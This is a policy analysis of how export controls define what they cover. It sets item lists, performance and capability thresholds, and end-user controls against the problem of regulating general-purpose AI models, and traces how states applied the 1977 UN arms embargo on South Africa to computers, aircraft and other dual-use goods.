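# Item Lists and Capability Thresholds in Dual-Use Controls: The UN Arms Embargo on South Africa and the Definition of Controlled AI Systems

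## Ways to define what an export control covers

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), export controls exist mainly to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of other items that threaten peace. An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons, and usually some of the items used to make or maintain them, to a named country or armed group. Its authority often comes from an international body such as the United Nations Security Council.

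Dual-use items are harder to identify than rifles or warships. SIPRI's *Dual–use and arms trade control* defines them as goods, software and technologies with potential for both civilian and military use. A truck can carry grain or soldiers, and a computer can run a payroll or design a warhead. If a control on such items is too narrow, an embargoed army can buy a similar product that it doesn't cover, and if it is too wide, suppliers need licences for ordinary civilian sales. Governments faced this problem under the UN embargo on South Africa, which from 1977 to 1994 banned "arms and related matériel of all types" without defining the phrase. They face it again in the rules on artificial intelligence in force in December 2026.

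### Who decides about a shipment

The exporter is the first to decide whether an item is controlled. *UK strategic export controls*, the UK government's guide for businesses, says exporters must find out whether an item needs a licence, and that exporting a controlled item without one is a crime that can lead to prison. American exporters look for a five-character code on the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items. *Classify your item*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes three ways to find the code: ask the manufacturer, work it out from the list, or request an official ruling. An item with no code usually needs no licence, so officials may never look at a shipment the exporter has judged uncontrolled.

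British border officers may detain goods and consult the country's licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit. If the office is worried about military use in an embargoed country, it informs the exporter in writing that this particular export needs a licence. The UK government's *Military end-use controls*, guidance last updated in May 2026, describes a similar letter that a company can receive while its licence application is pending. If the company then withdraws the application, it still needs a licence to send the same item to the same customer.

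The lists come largely from four groups of supplier states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use items). Member states then write the agreed lists into national law.

### The methods of definition

Suppose that a government wants to keep trucks from a foreign army. It could write the control in any of these ways.

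| Method | What the control covers | A version for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | A general class, with no list of its members | "Military vehicles and related equipment" |
| Item list | The goods it names or describes, and nothing else | Three named models of armoured truck |
| Performance threshold | Items above a measured technical figure | Trucks that carry more than five tonnes |
| Capability threshold | Items that reach a set level at a task in a test | Trucks that can cross a muddy trial field with a full load |
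| End-user control | Whatever goes to a given recipient | Any truck, or spare tyre, for the army |
| Catch-all clause | Unlisted items meant for a prohibited use or user | A farm truck, if the seller knows that the buyer will mount a rocket launcher on it |

Performance and capability thresholds look similar but need different evidence. A truck's payload is a measure of performance, and the manufacturer can read it off a specification sheet. Crossing a field is a capability, and the result of a test depends partly on the driver, the tyres and the number of attempts. A failed test may therefore mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

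Real controls mix these methods. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) sorts dual-use items into categories such as nuclear materials, electronics and computers. But many entries on item lists name a product and set a performance threshold for it, so a computer is not controlled merely because the list has a category for computers. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* instructs American exporters, whose list has a similar structure, to find the right entry and then check that their item meets its technical specifications.

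Control lists also contain broad wording. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI writes that software is often controlled because it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, while technical information is controlled only when it is "required" to reach the performance that the list controls. Governments differ over how strictly to interpret "specially designed", so the same program can be controlled in one country and not in another, even when both use the same list.

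Catch-all clauses control items that are not on the lists. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, an unlisted item needs authorisation under EU rules if it is for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as a part in military equipment that left the EU illegally. Member states may also require authorisation for other unlisted items on grounds of public security.

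Under British rules, whether an unlisted item is controlled can depend on what the exporter knows. A company that knows its commercial spare parts will go into a military aircraft in one of 17 embargoed destinations must contact the licensing office, even though the parts are on no list. A company selling analytical equipment to a state university laboratory there may not know that military researchers also have access to it. In that case, the control applies only once the government has told the company so. This second form, called the enhanced military end-use control, covers any item meant for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, or for those who work for them. It exempts medical goods for civilians, ordinary consumer goods, and software and technology generally available to the public. Officials must also judge that the export could have a serious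 consequence, such as internal repression or a threat to national security.

Embargoes vary in the same way. SIPRI recorded in its 2024 yearbook that the UN and EU embargoes on Iran and North Korea covered dual-use items on the nuclear and missile suppliers' lists. Those on Somalia covered certain Wassenaar-listed items useful for making improvised bombs, and the EU embargo on Russia extended to military end users. Each embargo relied on an existing list or named a type of recipient, and none required a general definition of "dual-use".

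### Rules, standards and five yardsticks

Legal scholars call a precise figure, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, a rule, and a loose phrase, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or an official settles the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

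A rule takes more work to write than a standard because the lawmaker has to study the subject first, but a standard is harder to comply with because everyone subject to it has to work out what it requires. If thousands of similar shipments leave every year, one study by the lawmaker spares thousands of exporters the same work. If shipments are rare and dissimilar, much of that study would be wasted. People are also more likely to obey a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires.

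By this account, item lists and performance thresholds are rules, and "arms and related matériel" is a standard. The British letter to an exporter falls in between, because it turns the loose term "military use" into a rule for one item and one customer before the goods leave. That gives the exporter certainty, but an official has to spend time on every case. Technical change weakens the case for lists, because the lawmaker must study the item again whenever the technology advances.

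Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, and the distinction matters for control lists. The common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones is largely about simple rules. A rule with enough conditions can fit its purpose as closely as a standard does, but someone must draft those conditions and every exporter must read them.

For AI, the fullest set of tests comes from Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, who drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good legislative practice. A definition should avoid covering too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. With precision and understandability taken together as certainty for the exporter, that leaves five yardsticks for judging an export control:

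- Over-inclusion: how many harmless exports does the control catch? A ban on all trucks catches milk tankers.
- Under-inclusion: how many harmful exports does it miss? A list of three armoured models misses the fourth.
- Certainty: can the exporter tell beforehand whether a licence is necessary?
- Cost of checking: how much work does the answer take, and does the exporter have the information? A payload figure is on the data sheet, while a buyer's intentions are not.
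- Survival of change: does the control still fit after the item has changed, whether a manufacturer brings out a new version or a buyer alters the old one?

Schuett argued against using the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law, because it covers everything from game-playing programs to medical diagnosis. Lawmakers could instead define the scope by how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do, but none of these criteria works alone. For example, a law on machines that can physically handle objects would cover both industrial robots and vending machines. Schuett proposed combining criteria, as in a law covering facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on a particular training method. Export lists combine criteria in much the same way by putting thresholds inside product entries.

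Schuett was rather optimistic about definitions based on capabilities, rating them as precise, practicable and flexible. However, the examples were mostly yes-or-no traits, such as whether a machine can move things or whether it makes decisions without a human. Skill at a dangerous task comes in degrees and takes testing to establish, so the ratings for precision and practicability do not apply to definitions based on such skill. Schuett also doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. The EU has since written a less ambitious kind of generality into law.

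### What a general-purpose AI model is

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), quotes the Act's test, under which such a model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A large language model that can draft contracts and debug software would qualify, but a program that only spots faulty parts on a production line would not.

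Such a model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as it processes enormous quantities of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. A training-compute threshold sets a cut-off at a particular number of operations.

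Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. The result is a derivative model with different weights and perhaps different abilities. Developers also build models into systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access, filters and other software.

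A developer can give people access to a model in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for export control. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send questions through a website or programming interface, which allows it to filter requests and close accounts. Or it can make the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot get them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

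### Why a model is harder to define than a truck

Unlike trucks, which a smuggler must physically move across a border, a model's weights are a file that can be copied any number of times without giving up the original. SIPRI's Brockmann notes that transfers of models are almost always intangible and therefore much harder for authorities to detect, so enforcement has to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers and companies may not realise that they are exporters.

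A truck also changes little after it leaves the factory. A mechanic can add armour, but each vehicle needs parts and labour, and an inspector can see the result. Fine-tuning a model may leave the file's size and format unchanged, and someone who has done it once can copy the altered model for free. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, researchers have used fewer than 100 examples to undo protective training in open-weight models. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models that include malicious fine-tuning, and adds that such assessments are still uncommon. Even with unchanged weights, a model can do more if developers connect it to tools and planning software or let it work on a problem for longer.

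A truck has to be physically present where it is used, but a user abroad can query an AI model whose weights never leave the developer's data centre. A control triggered by an item crossing the border would miss that use unless it also covered remote access.

These properties make AI models hard to fit into the existing categories. The tests of "specially designed" and "required" work for a model built to guide a missile, but they are hard to apply to a model that can also do civilian tasks such as booking flights. Export controls also generally exempt software and information in the public domain, and a freely downloadable model arguably qualifies. Brockmann judges that extending the lists to every general model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

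Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) were even more pessimistic in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They argued that attempts to deny access to a technology will probably fail if it consists almost wholly of software. Governments have a better chance with hardware that depends on scarce materials or on parts from a few suppliers, because officials can then watch a small number of physical points in the supply chain.

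## What Resolution 418 banned in 1977 and how states applied it

From 1948 until the early 1990s, South Africa's white minority ruled through apartheid, a legal system of racial segregation. In August 1963, the UN Security Council first asked states to stop arming the country. According to SIPRI's *Non-mandatory UN arms embargo on South Africa*, Resolution 181 called for an end to sales of arms, ammunition and military vehicles. Four months later, Resolution 182 added equipment and materials for making and maintaining arms inside South Africa. Both resolutions were voluntary, so governments could keep selling arms without breaching any international obligation.

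The UN Security Council's *Resolution 282 (1970)* expanded the request, calling on states to withhold "all vehicles and equipment" meant for the South African armed forces and paramilitary organisations. It also asked states to revoke the military licences and patents they had granted, and to stop giving military training. The clause on vehicles and equipment was an end-user control, so it covered delivery vans as well as armoured cars. Twelve members voted in favour, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

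### From a request to an order

At the UN Security Council's *2045th Meeting* (1977), on 31 October, the American representative, Andrew Young, conceded that the voluntary embargo had failed to stop the flow of arms. A crackdown that the South African government announced on 19 October had persuaded the United States to support an embargo under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose measures every member state must carry out. Young described the crackdown as an end to all political expression by black and white opponents of apartheid.

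The African and Western members agreed on a binding arms embargo but not on how much else to include. Benin, Libya and Mauritius put four drafts to the vote. The Council unanimously adopted the first, which condemned South Africa. The other three won ten votes to five but failed because France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed them. One of the failed drafts dealt with arms. The version the Security Council circulated in March, which the sponsors later revised, would have obliged states to carry out the fourth paragraph of Resolution 282 in full, making the end-user control binding. It would also have barred any cooperation with South Africa in nuclear development, including civilian work.

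Canada's representative argued that such measures work only if the whole Council backs them. Young raised a more practical objection, that if the United States acted alone, an American-owned subsidiary in another country might do what the US government had forbidden at home.

India's representative, Rikhi Jaipal, the Council's president that month, circulated a compromise the same evening. Canada and West Germany promptly submitted their own version, and the representative of Mauritius complained that they had "hijacked and somewhat disfigured" Jaipal's text. The two countries withdrew it four days later, at the UN Security Council's *2046th Meeting* (1977), where all 15 members voted for a new draft based largely on an Indian working paper. This draft became Resolution 418, the Council's first use of Chapter VII against a UN member.

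Some representatives were dissatisfied with the resolution's wording. Benin's representative recalled that an earlier African draft had been "more explicit" about the arms embargo. Britain's representative, Ivor Richard, voted for the resolution and then told the Council that it was "not at all clear" what "related matériel" meant.

### What the paragraphs covered

In paragraph 2 of Resolution 418, the Security Council ordered all states to stop any provision to South Africa of "arms and related matériel of all types". "Provision" includes gifts and loans as well as sales. Matériel means military equipment and supplies, but "related" is harder to interpret. A rifle's telescopic sight is plainly related to arms, and a telephone exchange for a barracks might be.

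The examples after the word "including" are weapons and ammunition, military vehicles and equipment, paramilitary police equipment, and spare parts for all of these. The list is not exhaustive, so the embargo also covered types of weapon it did not mention. But the examples also lead readers to think of recognisably military articles. The 1970 request had covered all vehicles for the armed forces, whereas the 1977 order mentioned "military vehicles". An ordinary lorry sold to the army clearly fell under the 1970 wording, but it fell under the 1977 wording only if "military" described its owner rather than the lorry itself. A government that wanted to keep selling lorries could choose the narrower reading.

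The rest of the sentence bans equipment, supplies and new licences for the manufacture or maintenance of the items already mentioned. This is the closest the resolution comes to dual-use items, since a lathe in a shell factory may be identical to one in a bicycle factory. The word "for" is ambiguous in the same way as "military", because it could refer to machines designed to make weapons or to any machine a buyer will use to make them. The United States later explained that its arms-export law did not generally regulate the capital goods needed for arms production unless those goods were on its munitions list.

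Resolution 418 has no comma between "all types of equipment and supplies" and the words that follow, so a very literal reader could take the phrase as a ban on equipment of every kind, including tractors and typewriters. Finland added commas in its decree that rule out this reading. After the vote, Richard remarked that delegates had spent the negotiations weighing individual words and "even commas".

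Paragraph 3, on existing contracts and licences, is weaker. The Council called on states to review them "with a view to terminating them" but did not order states to cancel them, although in 1970 it had asked outright for their revocation. Benin's representative had said that Africa expected most from the treatment of licences and contracts, because South Africa could already make many of its own arms.

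The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee Established by Resolution 421 (1977)* (1980) describes how governments treated existing contracts and licences. Some took Resolution 418 to mean that they had to review a licence before ending it, and could keep it in force after the review. France reported that it regarded its supply contracts as void in practice and would refuse to renew old licences. Italy replied that an Italian company had granted a licence for a military jet in 1964 with no termination clause, and that the South African manufacturer had built the aircraft entirely in South Africa since the late 1960s. Italy argued that withdrawing the licence now would hardly affect production. Most governments never told the committee what their reviews had found.

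In paragraph 4 the Council again used mandatory language, ordering states to refrain from any cooperation in "the manufacture and development of nuclear weapons". This wording defines the ban by end use. Reactors and enrichment equipment are not weapons, and the resolution omitted the African draft's wider phrase, "nuclear development". According to the chairman of the UN's Special Committee against Apartheid, France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took the paragraph to allow transfers of nuclear technology, equipment and even fissionable material. Some members of the Council's own committee defended the distinction between civilian and military work, saying that the whole idea of non-proliferation rests on it, but most thought that civilian cooperation could itself lead to a bomb.

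West Germany eventually dealt with part of this problem by adding certain mass spectrometers, which measure the isotopes in uranium, to the list of goods that needed an export permit, as it reported in 1980. An exporter could use a catalogue to check whether a product matched that entry, but could not check the phrase "development of nuclear weapons" this way.

Resolution 418 does not list dual-use goods or mention them under any name. SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on South Africa* places them in Resolution 591, which the Council adopted nine years later. People often describe Resolution 418 as a ban on a list of dual-use goods, probably because they attribute the whole embargo, as it stood at the end, to its first resolution. In 1980 the committee noted that nobody had compiled an internationally accepted list even of "arms and related matériel".

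### How governments turned the sentence into law

A Security Council resolution binds states, but in most countries customs officers and prosecutors need a national law to enforce it. Resolution 418 left each government to draft that law and asked only that the Secretary-General report on progress by 1 May 1978. At the request of the African states, the UN Security Council (1977) met again on 9 December and adopted Resolution 421, which set up a committee of all 15 Council members to monitor the embargo. The committee could examine the Secretary-General's report, ask governments for information and recommend improvements, but it had no investigators and no mandate to decide for all states what a disputed phrase meant.

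The Secretary-General received replies from 118 states. The UN Security Council's committee found that most governments simply declared that they intended to comply. Others cited existing laws, and only a few passed new ones. The committee reprinted the measures of five countries, which show how differently lawyers could interpret the same sentence of the resolution.

| Country | Legal text | Goods covered | Method |
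|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Decree of 16 December 1977 | The UN wording, almost unchanged | Broad category |
| Finland | Decree of 23 December 1977 | The UN wording, with a power to issue detailed directives | Broad category |
| Sweden | Decree in force from 1 January 1978 | Items in the annex to a 1973 ban on arms exports, equivalent police equipment, and supplies "especially intended" for making or maintaining either | Mainly an item list |
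| Denmark | Decree in force from 10 February 1978 | The UN wording under five headings, with "war matériel" and "components" added | Broad category |
| United Kingdom | Amended export order and a new order on licensing, in force from 24 March 1978 | One group of goods in the export order's schedule | Item list |

Copying the resolution was quick and kept the whole category. But a Norwegian manufacturer could learn no more from the decree than from the resolution about whether a particular radio was "related matériel". Finland's drafters seem to have expected such questions, since they allowed the government to issue more detailed directives "when necessary".

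Denmark also kept the category open and concentrated on who might evade the embargo. Its decree covered attempted sales, transport, and deliveries to businesses operated from South Africa, wherever those businesses were. Serious offenders faced up to three years in prison.

Sweden did the most to define the banned goods. A Swedish exporter could check the 1973 annex and get a fairly definite answer, at least about military equipment. But Swedish officials had compiled the annex before the embargo, to control arms exports in general. A civilian product useful to the South African army would be covered only if it was already listed or fitted one of the two additional headings. Sweden partly made up for this by banning an unusually wide range of conduct. Its citizens could not repair listed items for South Africa, load or store them, arrange deals in them or transfer inventions relating to them,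 even while abroad.

### The British schedule

Britain relied on the *Export of Goods (Control) Order 1970*, which had a long schedule of controlled goods. As originally drafted, the order required a licence for goods marked with the letter A, whatever their destination. Other goods in the schedule could go without a licence to the Commonwealth, Ireland, the United States and South Africa. So seven years after the first voluntary embargo, South Africa received the same treatment as Britain's closest partners for part of the list. In 1968 a trade minister had already told Parliament that police and military items without the letter A could go to South Africa "without restriction", and that the government notified exporters of trade opportunities (Hansard, 1968).

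By 1978 Britain reported that it granted no licences for arms to South Africa. Ted Rowlands, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government would carry out Resolution 418 under the existing order, with some amendments (Hansard, 1978). Three months later Britain told the UN that its controls had already covered the goods in the resolution, except for certain paramilitary police equipment, which it had now added.

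That assurance depends on what "related matériel" meant, the question Richard had raised in New York. He had not known the answer in November, but by April British officials were sure that their schedule contained nearly all such matériel. In effect they had defined the UN's category by their own list. This gave British exporters much more certainty than Norwegian ones had, and the list was easy to check. But a product missing from the schedule could be lawful to export even if another government considered it under embargo.

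Britain needed a second law for new licensing deals. The UK Government's *South Africa (United Nations Arms Embargo) (Prohibited Transactions) Order 1978* prohibited agreements to use patents, designs or techniques for making or maintaining the scheduled goods in South Africa. It applied only to scheduled goods "specially designed" for military or paramilitary police purposes, and only to techniques "specially devised or formulated" for making or maintaining them. General engineering knowledge that would help an arms factory therefore seems to have fallen outside this order, though the UN's wording was broad enough to cover a licence for it.

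Britain was slow to implement Resolution 418, which was supposed to take effect "forthwith". The main orders came into force nearly five months after the vote, and the UK Government's *South Africa (Prohibited Exports and Transactions) (Overseas Territories) Order 1978* only on 14 December 1978. The schedule of controlled goods also had to be revised. By the time of the UK Government's *Export of Goods (Control) Order 1985*, the rules barred exports to South Africa and Namibia of specialised components of listed military equipment, "whether or not" the schedule named them. The drafters had added this small, broad category to the item list because nobody could name every part.

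### Older laws and total bans

Thirteen states, including West Germany, Switzerland and Ghana, told the UN they would use existing legislation. In Papers Past's *N.Z. backs S.A. arms embargo*, a November 1977 newspaper report, New Zealand's acting prime minister said the country's law already covered the resolution's main points but would need some changes. Austria used a federal law that required permission to export military material, and a separate ordinance specified the material.

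In June 1980 the Council followed up with Resolution 473, which called on states to enact "effective national legislation" where appropriate. Twenty-six states had replied by 12 September, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 473*. The Netherlands cited its Import and Export Act of 1962, supplemented by arrangements on transport and licensing. South Korea had banned all exports of military matériel to South Africa and forbidden even business negotiations about it.

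Some governments did not need to define arms. India had prohibited nearly all trade with South Africa since 1946, except for minor items such as letters and books, and the Soviet Union stated that it had no economic relations with the country. A total ban is easy to apply and avoids disputes over dual-use goods such as lathes, but it also blocks every harmless export. None of South Africa's large Western trading partners was ready to impose one.

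### What a broad category gains and loses

The Council reached agreement four days after three drafts had failed, and the vagueness of the text must have helped. If delegates had needed to agree on a list, they would have had to argue over each aircraft engine and radio, and Western suppliers would have had a reason to object to particular entries. The category "arms" also survived technical change, since it covered a missile designed in 1985 without an amendment to the resolution.

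The lack of a definition did little harm for plainly military goods. In 1978 some 30,000 long-range artillery shells from a Canadian firm, Space Research Corporation, reached the South African port of Durban. Nobody disputed that the shells were arms. Canada prosecuted the firm under its general export-permit law for the shipment and for false documents, and the firm pleaded guilty. The UN Security Council's committee accepted that states could enforce the embargo through such general laws, but it wanted every state to pass a law specifically for the embargo, which it thought would be harder to evade.

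States differed over goods nearer the edge of the category. If a company had wanted to sell the South African army an unarmed lorry of civilian design in 1978, a Norwegian official would have had to decide whether it was a "military vehicle". In Sweden and Britain, the answer would have depended on an annex or a schedule written for other purposes. An American company could not have made the sale, because Washington had banned all exports to the South African army and police. An Indian company could not have made it either. Yet all five governments could tell the UN that they were complying in full.

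Within one country, appeals to a higher court can gradually give a standard, in Kaplow's sense, a common meaning, but Resolution 418 had no equivalent process. Dozens of governments decided separately what it covered, and several of them had exporters with a stake in the result. The broad category therefore made the embargo easy to agree on but hard to apply uniformly. The United States told the UN that its ban on all sales to the South African army and police went "beyond the requirements" of the Council's resolutions, so even a government with a strict end-user control did not think Resolution 418 required one.

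In April 1979 the chairman of the Special Committee against Apartheid complained that governments were treating the resolution as merely confirming the old voluntary embargo and tended "to define arms in the most restrictive way". Abdul Minty, director of the World Campaign against Military and Nuclear Collaboration with South Africa, urged the Council's committee to analyse the laws of the traditional suppliers. One committee member wanted to hire a consultant to do this. Another replied that the analysis would be pointless unless all states first promised to close any loopholes found.

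## Disputes over computers, aircraft and other dual-use goods, 1978–1985

In April 1979 Abdul Minty gave the UN Security Council's committee examples of sales to South Africa that he regarded as breaches of the embargo. Hardly any of the goods were weapons, and they included computers, transport planes, light aircraft and a communications system. The supplier governments mostly defended the sales as civilian rather than denying them. Italy welcomed the acknowledgement of the "objective difficulties" of defining armaments without an internationally accepted classification.

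### Computers for the police and an arms plant

Minty accused ICL, a British computer manufacturer, of supplying computers to the South African authorities for the police and for a weapons plant. He said the British government responded to complaints by arguing that the embargo did not cover the computers because they were not part of a weapons system.

That test works for a gunsight or an aircraft engine, but it excludes nearly everything a police force does with a computer. Conrad reported in *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* (1982) that ICL had also beaten IBM to the contract for the passbook system, which the government used to control the movements of black South Africans. IBM's machines held the population register of seven million people whom the government classified as white, Asian or "coloured". These were record-keeping computers of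 a kind any large employer might own. Britain could have argued that the Council had imposed the embargo because South Africa's acquisition of arms threatened peace, and that files on citizens were a separate matter.

Britain had a weaker case on the arms plant. Resolution 418 also banned equipment for manufacturing weapons, and a computer that runs a weapons factory seems to fit that description about as well as a lathe.

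### Aircraft with a civilian version

Lockheed, an American manufacturer, made the C-130 Hercules military transport and a civilian version of it, the L-100. After 1970 the United States approved the sale of six L-100s to South Africa, according to *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979), an article in an American law journal. The company Safair maintained South Africa's L-100s. Minty said that the South African government owned all of Safair, while the United States said that the government owned part of it.

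Minty was also concerned about spare parts. The South African Air Force had seven C-130s, and some of the parts that American companies were still exporting for the L-100 also fitted them. He asked how the C-130s were still flying if suppliers had really been refusing military spares for three years.

The United States answered in April 1980 that Safair logged every part it used and that American officials frequently reviewed the log. The United States knew from its own large C-130 fleet how fast the parts wore out, and it calculated that Safair was not receiving enough of them to maintain its own planes and supply the air force as well. This check was a better safeguard than a buyer's promise, but it relied on Safair's own records and could reveal only a diversion large enough to leave the civilian planes short. The United States agreed with Minty that the air force's C-130s must be getting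 parts from somewhere, said that it didn't know where, and suggested that the committee investigate. Some of the parts may have come from old stock, since American suppliers had sold C-130 parts under contracts that predated even the voluntary embargo.

The dispute over light aircraft was about who was buying them. Minty told the UN Security Council's committee that the air force had received Cessnas and Swearingen Merlins, both American makes, and that its air commando squadrons flew privately owned planes. He did not know whether the manufacturers had sold to the military directly or private buyers had passed the planes on. The United States replied that it licensed sales of civilian aircraft only to non-military buyers. Each buyer had to certify that the plane would not serve police, military or paramilitary purposes and promise not to resell it without American approval. Staff from its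 embassy in Pretoria then carried out end-use checks to see how the buyer was using the plane.

A buyer's certificate that goods were for private use had limited value, because the South African state could legally take them. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* points out that a 1957 law let the military commandeer any article it needed for defence or for putting down disorder, and that a 1970 law let the state seize any goods it thought necessary for security. An owner could certify in good faith that a Cessna was for private use and later lose it to the army.

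How strictly American officials applied the export rules seems to have mattered at least as much as what the rules said. American aircraft sales to South Africa averaged $30 million a year in the late 1960s and more than $170 million a year from 1974 to 1976. They fell to $13 million in the first half of 1977, after Jimmy Carter's administration began applying the existing guidelines more strictly but before it wrote any new rules.

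Italy dealt with a similar problem by treating South Africa as a special case. Its law required export licences only for military aircraft, and Italy classed three light models that Minty had mentioned, the AL-60, the AM-3C and the Piaggio P-166, as civilian or liaison planes. Italy said, however, that in 1972 it had extended the licence requirement to civilian aircraft bound for South Africa, and that it had since granted no licences for planes or spare parts. Italian officials therefore no longer had to judge whether a plane was military or whether its buyer was telling the truth.

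### Advokaat and the isotope instruments

West Germany had sold South Africa a system called Advokaat, which Minty called a communications system and a West German government brochure apparently called a radar system. The government said in the brochure that it had delivered the system for civilian purposes only, and it maintained that Advokaat had little military significance. The system may well have helped to track merchant ships, but it was based at a military site, Silvermine, near the naval base at Simon's Town. A South African defence white paper described Silvermine as the centre from which commanders directed the country's maritime forces.

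The other West German case concerned the isotope-measuring instruments that the government put on its control list in 1980. An enrichment plant needs them to check its product, but they also have many other uses. Minty complained that West Germany had not stopped the company Varian MAT from exporting them to South Africa, which had a secret enrichment plant at Valindaba.

West Germany issued six-month certificates stating that particular goods needed no export authorisation. It told the committee that Varian MAT had received none for exporting such instruments to South Africa since mid-1979. The 1980 list entry came with a policy of refusing sales to South Africa unless the seller could clearly establish that the instruments would not be used for enrichment or other sensitive nuclear work.

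### What each method would have caught

| Disputed goods | Item list | Performance threshold | End-user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL computers | Only with an entry for ordinary computers | Only if set low enough to catch record-keeping machines | Yes for the police; for the arms plant, only if arms makers counted as military |
| L-100 aircraft | Yes, if the list named the model | Yes, because a limit on payload would treat both versions alike | No, as long as Safair counted as a civilian buyer |
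| Shared spare parts | Yes, but the ban would also ground the civilian fleet | No, because the part is the same in both planes | Only if somebody could trace parts passed to the air force |
| Light aircraft | Only with an entry so wide that it also caught crop-sprayers | No, because the planes were small and slow | Yes for sales to the air force, no for sales to private owners |
| Advokaat | Yes, with an entry for the right kind of system | Possibly, through a limit on range | Yes, if officials looked at where the system was installed |
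| Isotope instruments | Yes, from 1980 | Possibly, through a limit on precision | Not if a civilian nuclear body was the buyer; a catch-all clause for enrichment would have caught them |

A list could have covered all of these goods, but only if its drafters had anticipated each one, and several of the entries would have blocked much harmless trade. Thresholds work poorly here because the South African forces did not need exceptional machines. As an example, police can keep files on a slow computer. An end-user control, the method the United States chose, fits most of the direct sales to the security forces.

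### The American ban on sales to the military and police

American officials had tried looser versions of this control before. According to *U.S. Exports to South Africa* (1982), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lyndon Johnson's administration required licences for civilian goods that the South African army or police might use, and often refused them. From 1970 Richard Nixon's administration granted such licences unless it had strong reason to suspect a military or police buyer. Under these guidelines, according to *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa*, the administration approved exports of 25 helicopters, the civilian version of the Huey used in Vietnam, and even computers for tracking military supplies.

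President Carter ordered a ban on all sales to the South African police and military on 28 November 1977, three weeks after the Council adopted Resolution 418. The commerce secretary, Juanita Kreps, asked for an exception to let companies keep servicing goods they had already sold legally. She argued that American exporters had built their reputation partly on fast repairs, and that earlier controls had nearly always allowed such servicing. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1978) gave companies two months, during which they had to tell their customers to find another repairer. The new regulations appeared in the Federal Register (1978) on 22 February.

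The regulations combined a list with an end-user control. The list covered arms-making machinery and related goods, such as equipment for producing military explosives, which could not be exported to anyone in South Africa. The end-user control covered "any commodity" that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, was for the military or police or for servicing their equipment. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell a typewriter ribbon to an army office, and under the same regulations the government would not grant one.

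Other clauses dealt with indirect supply. A company could not send technical data for the security forces to use, and it had to tell buyers of certain other data in writing not to pass on what they made with it. Foreign manufacturers could not put American parts into products that they knew, or had reason to know, were going to the South African military or police. Crime-control equipment needed a licence whoever the buyer was.

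For the end-user control, the drafters had to define who counted as military or police, rather than what counted as "arms and related matériel". In September 1978 the Commerce Department published an interpretation that included the prisons department, the Bureau of State Security and highway patrolmen. It left out the National Institute of Defence Research, so an exporter could sell the institute goods such as computers unless the exporter knew or had reason to know that they were for military or police research.

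The United States went somewhat further on computers, telling the UN Security Council's committee in a May 1979 note that it would also refuse sales to agencies directly involved in administering apartheid. The conditions it placed on other computer licences varied with the buyer and the size of the machine.

### How American computers still reached the security forces

The best-documented leak passed through Britain. According to Conrad, the South African police received a computer system in 1978 that ICL had assembled in the United Kingdom with nine disk storage units made by Control Data, an American company. Control Data denied responsibility, and the Commerce Department investigated. Citing press reports, *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* says that Control Data was believed to have sold the equipment to a British firm, which installed it and exported the finished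 units. American rules barred sales to the police, but if Britain applied the test that Minty had attributed to it, it would have treated the complete system as an ordinary civilian product and allowed its export.

The clause on American parts was meant to prevent this, but it applied only if Control Data or ICL knew or had reason to know where the system was going. South Africa's purchasing system made it easy for the companies to avoid knowing. Conrad writes that the State Tender Board, a central purchasing agency, bought equipment for several departments, including the military, and could conceal which of them would use it.

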